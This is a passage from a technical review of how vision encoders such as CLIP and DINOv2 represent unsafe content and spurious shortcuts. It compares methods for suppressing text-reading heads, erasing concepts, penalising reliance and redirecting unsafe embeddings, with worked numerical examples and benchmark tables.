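There is less evidence for image encoders. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that mainly detected pornographic content and a "toxic" neuron that responded to both hate speech and sexual content. The toxic neuron would be a poor basis for a filter on a platform with different rules for hate speech and sexual content. Gentile and colleagues' SITH method describes an encoder's weights in words, without using unsafe pictures. They used it to identify directions associated with nudity, violence and other unsafe content, and suppressing these directions changed image search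 only slightly. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) and *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) also aim to make CLIP less responsive to such content.

Image generators also seem to have distinctive patterns for different concepts. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) measures how sensitive every attention head is to a word in the prompt and puts the results in one vector. It builds a reference vector for nudity from sexual prompts, on the hypothesis that different concepts produce clearly different vectors.

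An auditor can also search an SAE's dictionary by comparing each feature's activity on unsafe and harmless pictures, but the result depends heavily on which harmless pictures are used. If they are all landscapes, a feature that detects people, faces or bare skin will look like a nudity feature. The harmless set should therefore include difficult cases, such as swimmers, patients in surgery and classical paintings. Pictures without people can be too easy, as CLIP-classifier classified them almost perfectly.

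Art is particularly hard to moderate. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found that the errors depended on the subject's gender and the artistic style. They also found clear technical limitations, especially when a classifier had only visual information. Even if an encoder represents nudity in a painting correctly, the filter must also determine whether the rules allow it, and Bao and colleagues point out that these rules differ between regions, cultures and communities.

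### Written words that override the picture

CLIP can recognize text in an image, and that text can outweigh everything else in the picture. When Goh and colleagues printed "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten text could also mislead the model. Multimodal neurons help explain these errors. One finance neuron responded to both piggy banks and printed dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank.

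Relying on the text in a picture is a shortcut when the task is to recognise objects. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading those words helps an encoder match pictures with captions. In a moderation system, misleading text could cause the filter to miss an unsafe picture or flag a harmless one.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that read text in five CLIP models. They trained sparse transcoders, which resemble SAEs, on the last fifth of each image encoder's layers. Each head had its own set of features, so the researchers could trace each feature to its head. They then used two measures to identify the text-reading heads.

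The clarity score from SemanticLens is the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats has high clarity because its images show similar cats, while a feature for a printed word has low clarity because the word can appear on a camera, a shop or a book. Low clarity could also mean that a feature has no clear meaning, so the score is not enough by itself.

The other measure uses pictures to which the researchers had added text in a known place. It estimates how much more active a feature would become if the head paid more attention to patch p:

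attribution = aₚ (gₚ − b)

Here aₚ is the head's current attention to the patch, gₚ measures how well the patch's content matches the feature, and b is the attention-weighted average of g over the whole image. Let T be the average positive attribution for patches with text and O the average for the rest. The text score is T / (T + O). If T is 0.06 and O is 0.02, the score is 0.75, so the feature depends mostly on the text.

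Liu and colleagues averaged the clarity and text scores over each head's features. In the late layers, heads with low clarity tended to have high text scores, which supports the idea that they read text. The researchers selected heads whose clarity was more than one standard deviation below their layer's average, or whose text score was far enough above the layer's average text score. A rule based on the average will usually select some heads even in a layer where none reads text, so an auditor still has to test what the selected heads do.

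The test stopped the selected heads from copying information from the picture's patches into the summary vector that becomes the embedding. The table shows how often the five models then recognised the object, on average. The last four columns cover pictures with misleading text. Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are earlier methods that need labelled images.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic text |
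|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads with low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads with high text scores | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

Both ways of choosing heads worked well, which is strong evidence that these heads carry much of the misleading signal. The advantage over Dyslexify is less certain on PAINT, where Dyslexify reportedly reached 72.2% using more data. In the largest model, switching off the heads also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points, a larger drop than the averages show.

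Liu and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. The loss in the largest model fell to 0.4 points. On pictures with misleading text, average accuracy was slightly lower than when the heads were always switched off, but still far above that of the unmodified models.

The tests covered object recognition, where the written words were always misleading. In moderation, the words may be the reason a picture is harmful, as when someone adds a slur to an ordinary photograph. A filter for hateful memes needs to process the text, so switching off these heads could make it miss the pictures it is meant to catch. Switching them off only for pictures with strong text signals would not help, because those include the memes. A moderation system could instead use one encoder with the heads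 switched off for the scene and a separate text reader for the words.

### Filters in use

Some of this research probably applies to software that people use today. NVIDIA's documentation page *image.classifiers.nsfw* describes a filter for sexually explicit pictures, a small network that runs on CLIP embeddings. The page links to a detector from LAION, which released CLIP-classifier, so NVIDIA's filter may be CLIP-classifier or a closely related model. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a filter that can flag posts automatically. Its four categories are among NSFW-CNN's five, but it may use a different model.

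Much less is public about the large platforms. Bao and colleagues list commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and others that more than 200 enterprises use. But Leu and colleagues tested filters that anyone can download. A platform may use a different model, a different threshold and human reviewers, so its false-alarm rate for women, for example, could be much higher or lower than the rates in the table. To measure a platform's error rates, an outside auditor would need a sample of what it removed and what it left up, labeled by people who know its rules.

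User surveys can't measure how often moderation filters make mistakes. Bao and colleagues cite a British survey in which 55% of 14- to 17-year-olds had seen inappropriate sexual or violent content online, mostly without searching for it. Moderation therefore misses a lot. But the survey didn't count the pictures that filters had blocked, so we can't calculate a miss rate from it. It also didn't cover harmless pictures that filters removed.

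## Removing a concept from an encoder

"Removing" a concept can mean three things. Erasure makes the concept unreadable, so that nobody can tell from an embedding whether a radiograph shows a drain. A reliance fix leaves the concept readable but stops a particular classifier from using it. Redirection moves the embeddings of unsafe inputs, so that a picture of a gun is embedded close to a similar but harmless picture.

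These aims need different tests. It is evidence of erasure if probes can no longer detect the drain. A reliance fix has worked if adding or removing a drain no longer changes the diagnosis, even if a probe still detects the drain perfectly. The usual test for redirection is to run an image search with an unsafe query and check what it returns.

Choosing the wrong aim can do harm. A hospital might use one encoder both for a pneumothorax detector, which shouldn't rely on drains, and for a program that checks the position of tubes, which has to detect them. Erasing drains from the encoder could help the pneumothorax detector but would break the tube checker. A moderation filter has to recognise violence to block it, so erasing violence from its encoder would defeat its purpose. If the filter treats women's faces as a sign of nudity, the aim should be to stop it relying on that cue.

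### Projection and LEACE

The simplest kind of erasure is projection. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, projection replaces each embedding x with

x′ = x − (x · v) v

The new embedding has no component along v, but this erases the concept only if v is the right direction. *LEACE* (2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when images with and without the concept have the same average embedding. The direction to remove is therefore that of the difference between the averages:

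δ = (average embedding with the concept) − (average embedding without it)

In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers and half the radiographs show a drain. The average embedding is (1, 0) with a drain and (−1, 0) without one, so the difference δ is (2, 0). Projecting out δ sets the first number to zero, which erases the information about the drain and everything else that number held.

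LEACE erases the concept with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula is

x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average of all the embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the first number in the example has a variance of 3, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The formula then turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). It replaces the first number with the best linear guess from the second, which has no average difference between the groups. The average squared change is 2, compared with 3 for projection. A smaller change is useful when a classifier trained on the original embeddings has to keep working on the edited ones.

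### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after erasure, one number in the encoder's output is always 0 for pictures with a land background, and is 2 or −2 equally often for pictures with water. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe fails, but squaring the number gives 0 for land and 4 for water.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2 to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds while using LEACE to remove the background concept at layer 9. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers, because later layers can multiply their inputs, which makes the hidden pattern linear.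 An auditor who used only a linear probe at layer 9 would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone.

Erasure also runs into trouble when the concept is associated with the diagnosis, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In the invented hospital, 94.1% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 17.4% of those without one. Call the difference β, which is 0.767. Now suppose an eraser makes the average embedding the same for patients with and without a drain who share a diagnosis. Over all patients, the difference between those with and without a drain is then

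β × (average embedding with pneumothorax − average embedding without it)

LEACE requires this to be zero, which is possible only if the two diagnoses also have the same average. In that case, no linear classifier can detect pneumothorax. So if any linear signal of the disease survives LEACE, a signal of the drain must also survive among patients with the same diagnosis.

That leftover signal can make a drain count as evidence against pneumothorax. If having a pneumothorax raises a classifier's score on the erased embeddings by 1, a drain has to lower the score by 0.767 to cancel the overall association between drains and the score. A sick patient with a drain then scores only 0.233 above a healthy patient without one.

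He and colleagues found leftover signals of this kind in all four general-purpose encoders they tested on pairs of facial attributes. They also erased chest tubes from the embeddings of chest radiographs. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the erased embeddings was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

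Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and the amount of information left about tubes was within a preset margin of the amount left by LEACE. Their concern was privacy, but equal averages within each diagnosis would also help to stop a linear classifier from favouring patients with drains. Fitting TC-LEACE requires tube and diagnosis labels, and patients with all four combinations of the two.

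The same conflict may help explain why subtracting age and heart failure from chest X-ray embeddings reduced accuracy without narrowing the gaps between groups.

### Retraining the last layer

A model's reliance on a spurious concept may come from its classifier rather than its encoder. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced last-layer retraining, which assumes that a network learns the valid features well enough in ordinary training but gives them too little weight. The method freezes every layer except the last and refits that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

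The smallest group in the invented hospital has 25 radiographs, so a balanced set could take 25 from each of the four groups. Half of the patients with a drain and half of those without would then have a pneumothorax, so the drain alone would not predict pneumothorax. A probe could still find the drain as easily as before.

But 100 radiographs are few for an embedding with several hundred numbers, so the new layer could fit patterns that arose by chance. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines the method on medical data and concludes that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also needs labels for the shortcut and enough patients who break the pattern. Randomly shifting embeddings along a redness direction, as in the repair of the skin-cancer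 classifier, is one way to avoid needing a balanced set.

### Penalising reliance

Fel and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which the training data contain no counterexamples. They built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training pictures, in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. DINOv2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% with ordinary training.

They then added a penalty to the training loss:

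loss = classification loss + λ × average of (∇s · v)²

Here s is the classifier's score, v is the background direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity in brackets is the directional derivative that TCAV uses to test a network. For a linear classifier with weights w, this derivative is w · v, so the penalty pushes the weights to be perpendicular to the background direction.

When the whole network was trainable and the penalty was applied to the final embedding, several versions of this method reached 93–97.7%. When the encoder was frozen, projection and LEACE also came close to the accuracy of training on balanced data, but the penalties had the advantage of keeping the background readable, so an auditor could still check whether it affected the output.

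To find v, the researchers pasted 64 birds onto both kinds of background and took the difference between the average embeddings for the two backgrounds. These pairs supplied the information that the training set lacked. They are easy to make for birds, but it's much harder to produce convincing pairs of radiographs that differ only in whether a drain is present.

With frozen encoders, using the difference of averages as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using a linear probe's direction gave about 80%. The two-number example shows why. The best linear probe for the drain there has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels variation that the two share. But adding a drain moves the embedding along (1, 0). A classifier with weights (1, 1) is perpendicular to the probe, so it would incur no penalty, yet its score still rises when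 a drain appears. Since a concept activation vector is also a probe's weight vector, it can be poor for removing a concept even if it detects that concept well.

A penalty on a fixed direction could also fail when the encoder was trainable, because training moved the background information to another direction. Fel and colleagues therefore recalculated v during training. When they did so every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

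The penalty was only meant to stop the classifier from using the background, but some versions erased the background. One version multiplies the derivative by x · v, the amount of background in the embedding. This product is zero if the classifier ignores the background or if the encoder stops representing it. On the final embedding, training caused the encoder to stop representing the background, so it could no longer be read. The plain derivative kept it readable, so it is the better choice if someone will need to audit the system again.

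### Repairing the pneumothorax classifier

The same team used penalties to repair the CheXpert classifier, whose worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data.

They scored each radiograph by how strongly it activated the suspicious features that the SAE and the language model had picked out. Within each diagnosis, they treated the top 40% as showing the shortcut and the bottom 40% as not showing it, and discarded the rest. They matched the two sets into 240 pairs and used the average difference between the members of a pair as the first direction to penalise. They took further directions from the main ways the differences varied from pair to pair.

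Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains enter the chest from different sides and at different angles. With eight, some penalties did as well as or better than the classifier trained on balanced data. A single direction based on drain labels from an automatic detector closed most of the gap, whether used for a penalty or for erasure.

This result is encouraging, but 56% is low. It means 14 of the 25 patients in the worst group, and guessing would get half of them right. The researchers also chose the method's settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which required drain labels. A hospital without such labels could not have tuned the repair this way.

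### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

A classifier that can no longer use the drain may rely more on the monitor leads. Zhiheng Li and colleagues studied this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). In one of their datasets, both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on the other.

The effect can arise from simple arithmetic. In an invented example, the diagnosis is +1 for pneumothorax and −1 otherwise, and the two values are equally common. The classifier has three clues, each equal to the diagnosis plus its own independent random error. The table gives the weights that minimise the squared error, with and without the drain.

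| Clue | Variance of its error | Weight, all clues | Weight, drain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.25 | 0.5 | None |
| Monitor leads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Signs in the lung | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Removing the drain concept doubles the weight on the leads. For a patient with clear signs of pneumothorax and monitor leads but no drain, the original score was −0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = −0.125, so the classifier missed the disease. The new score is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is correct. But for a patient with a drain and no leads, the score falls from 0.375 to −0.25, so the repaired classifier misses a case that the original one caught.

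Worst-group accuracy may not show this if the auditor considered only drains when defining the groups. The auditor would also need to label the monitor leads and check accuracy for groups based on them before and after the repair.

Newer work suggests treating several shortcuts at once, but the evidence that this prevents the problem is weak. In Alavi's experiment with eight planted shortcuts, when one changed, the other seven could keep the answer the same. For CheXpert, Fel and colleagues suggest that the SAE-based directions may have done well because they covered several cues. However, a list of only tubes and lines worked about as well as the broader list that included printed text and image borders, so the comparison doesn't show that covering the extra cues helped. The reported groups also distinguished patients only by pneumothorax and drain.

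### Ablation and edits to CLIP's weights

Ablation removes a component of the network instead of a direction chosen from labelled examples. If an SAE writes an embedding as a sum of features, ablating feature j gives

x′ = x − aⱼvⱼ

Unlike projection, removing a feature changes only the images in which that feature is active. It may also leave part of the concept behind, because other features can point partly in the same direction. Suppose an image has a drain feature with activation 2 and a general tube feature with activation 1, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. After the drain feature is removed, the tube feature still contributes 0.6 along the drain direction. It is also hard to say what an ablation has fixed if nobody knows what the removed features represent, as with the three removed from a driving planner.

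SITH, the method that describes CLIP's weights in words, allows a more targeted edit. Each attention head writes along a set of output directions, and setting a direction's strength σ to zero prevents the head from writing along it. Gentile and colleagues used this to remove backgrounds from a CLIP model. For each of the 4,096 directions, a language model read the five phrases that described it and rated from 1 to 5 how closely they related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set σ to zero for every direction that scored at least 3.

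The edited encoder was tested on Waterbirds, where it classified pictures by their similarity to text. Two other edits served as comparisons. One removed the same number of random directions, and the other removed whole heads that an earlier method, TextSpan, had linked to backgrounds.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
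| Whole heads, chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is strong evidence that the descriptions identified directions that mattered, because removing random directions made the results slightly worse. The edit needed no training and no labelled pictures of birds. But it affects every system built on the encoder, so it would be a poor choice if any of them had to recognise places.

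The same approach was much less effective with harmful content. The language model rated the directions against seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Gentile and colleagues set σ to 0 for directions with a score of 4 or 5, and to −1 for those with a score of 3, which reverses the head's output along them. They then searched a mixed collection of safe and unsafe items. Each unsafe query had a safe counterpart, and the table shows how often the correct safe item was among the first ten results.

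| Encoder | Safe text query | Safe image query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 75.1% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| OpenCLIP, edited with SITH | 74.5% | 77.3% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

For unsafe text queries, the edit improved the result by only 0.2 percentage points. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this task, did far better, but the comparison isn't exact because it started from a different CLIP model.

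The effect was probably small partly because SITH edited only the image encoder, so an unsafe text query kept the same embedding. The task also differs from Waterbirds, where a bird classifier improves when the background stops affecting its predictions. Deleting "violence" from the embedding of a violent picture doesn't necessarily bring it close to the embedding of a particular peaceful picture.

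### Steering unsafe inputs to safe neighbours

Safe-CLIP trains the encoders to make that move. Its training data consist of sets of four items: a safe image and its caption, and an unsafe version of each. If x is the new embedding of an unsafe image and y is the original CLIP embedding of its safe counterpart, one part of the loss is

−cos(x, y)

which is lowest when the two point the same way. A contrastive loss like CLIP's own also pulls the unsafe image towards the safe caption and away from other captions. Further terms keep safe inputs close to where CLIP originally placed them.

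Removing a concept can greatly reduce an encoder's general accuracy. *SafeR-CLIP* reports that average accuracy on 11 image-classification datasets fell from 74.3% for CLIP to 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. It attributes part of the drop to badly matched training pairs. For example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with one about a cake next to fruit. The contrastive loss also pushed the unsafe image away from better matches, such as a caption about a child at a table.

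SafeR-CLIP instead sends each unsafe input to the most similar safe caption in the dataset. If u is the original embedding of the unsafe caption and t that of the chosen safe one, its loss for an unsafe image is

log(1 + exp[cos(x, u) − cos(x, t)])

The loss falls as the image's embedding moves away from its unsafe caption and towards the safe one. Training no longer treats other safe captions as wrong answers, and it starts with pairs that are already similar before adding harder ones.

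These changes raised average accuracy to 60.2%, still 14 points below CLIP. About half of that gap seems to come from the fine-tuning itself, because a control model fine-tuned only on safe data scored 67.3%.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, identified another source of damage in earlier datasets, which labelled every generated caption and image as unsafe. But a caption about fraud can produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room can produce a disturbing picture. In 47.7% of the generated pairs in their new dataset, the caption, the image or both were safe. ShieldCLIP labels captions and images separately and redirects only the unsafe ones.

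The next table shows how often the top search result for an unsafe query was harmful on the paper's test set. The accuracy column averages the six image-classification datasets the paper reports, and the last column shows the dataset on which ShieldCLIP lost the most accuracy.

| Encoder | Harmful result, text query | Harmful result, image query | Average accuracy | Accuracy on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
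| CLIP | 95.2% | 95.4% | 80.2% | 88.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 62.9% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0% | 23.1% | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 20.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

ShieldCLIP appears to lose little accuracy on average, but its accuracy on food photographs fell by 8.6 points. The average also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Safe-CLIP loses an average of 7 points on these six datasets and 22 on the 11 that SafeR-CLIP's developers used.

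Some of ShieldCLIP's advantage comes from its training data. When Poppi and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP on the new dataset, its rate of harmful results for text queries fell from 62.9% to 34.9%. For image queries it fell to 15.2%, lower than ShieldCLIP's. But on the older dataset's test images, the retrained Safe-CLIP still returned harmful results for 59.9% of image queries, compared with 22.6% for ShieldCLIP.

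Rankings on real unsafe images are less settled. *SafeR-CLIP* reported that 3.1–18.5% of the captions its encoder retrieved for these images were unsafe, depending on the source of the images. Poppi and colleagues reported 52.7–70.3% for the same encoder and sources. For text queries, *SafeR-CLIP* reported the higher rates, 16.9–37.2% compared with 0% in Poppi and colleagues' study. The studies used different sets of unsafe captions, which may explain some of the difference. An outside test on one fixed collection would be more informative than either set of figures.

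ShieldCLIP's text encoder also made the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer. The share of harmful pictures generated from a set of risky prompts fell from 38.1% to 3.5%. The classifiers used for these figures had also labelled the training images, but a separate classifier showed a similar drop, from 24.8% to 1.8%. Picture quality worsened somewhat. FID rose from 14.7 to 17.8, which means the generated pictures differed more, statistically, from real ones.

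Stronger redirection reduced harmful results further but worsened picture quality. One good score can mislead. With an extreme version of the loss that kept only the cosine terms, there were no harmful results for text queries, but every top result for an image query was harmful, and the generator's FID rose to 80.3.

These figures all measure whether the encoder leads a search engine or generator to safe content, not whether it can still recognise unsafe content. Some of the examples suggest that it can't. Poppi and colleagues gave LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, a photograph of a sink full of what looked like blood. With the original encoder, LLaVA mentioned blood and a possible injury. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink filled with water in a bathroom. That may suit a captioning service, but a moderation filter built on the same encoder could let the picture through. A platform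 that needs both redirection and moderation should run its filter on the original encoder and use the redirected one only for search or generation.

### Auditing the encoder again

Fine-tuning can make the tools from an earlier audit useless. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings and reapplied it after ordinary fine-tuning. Only 19% of the original features survived. The SAE's reconstruction error rose from 22% of the variance in the embeddings to 128%, which is worse than predicting a constant. If a drain feature in the old SAE stops responding after a repair, the information may have moved instead of disappearing, as the background did in DINOv2, so the auditor has to train a new SAE and fit new probes.

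A penalty on the overall change in the embeddings kept the error at 23% and preserved 67% of the features. The paper's proposed method, SAE-FT, controls the changes more closely. It penalises changes that the SAE can't describe and features that become active in images where they were inactive before. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the strength of features that were already active.

This makes the changes easier to inspect, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a shortcut. In a radiograph with a drain, the drain feature may already be active before fine-tuning, and the penalty on new features would not stop training from strengthening it.
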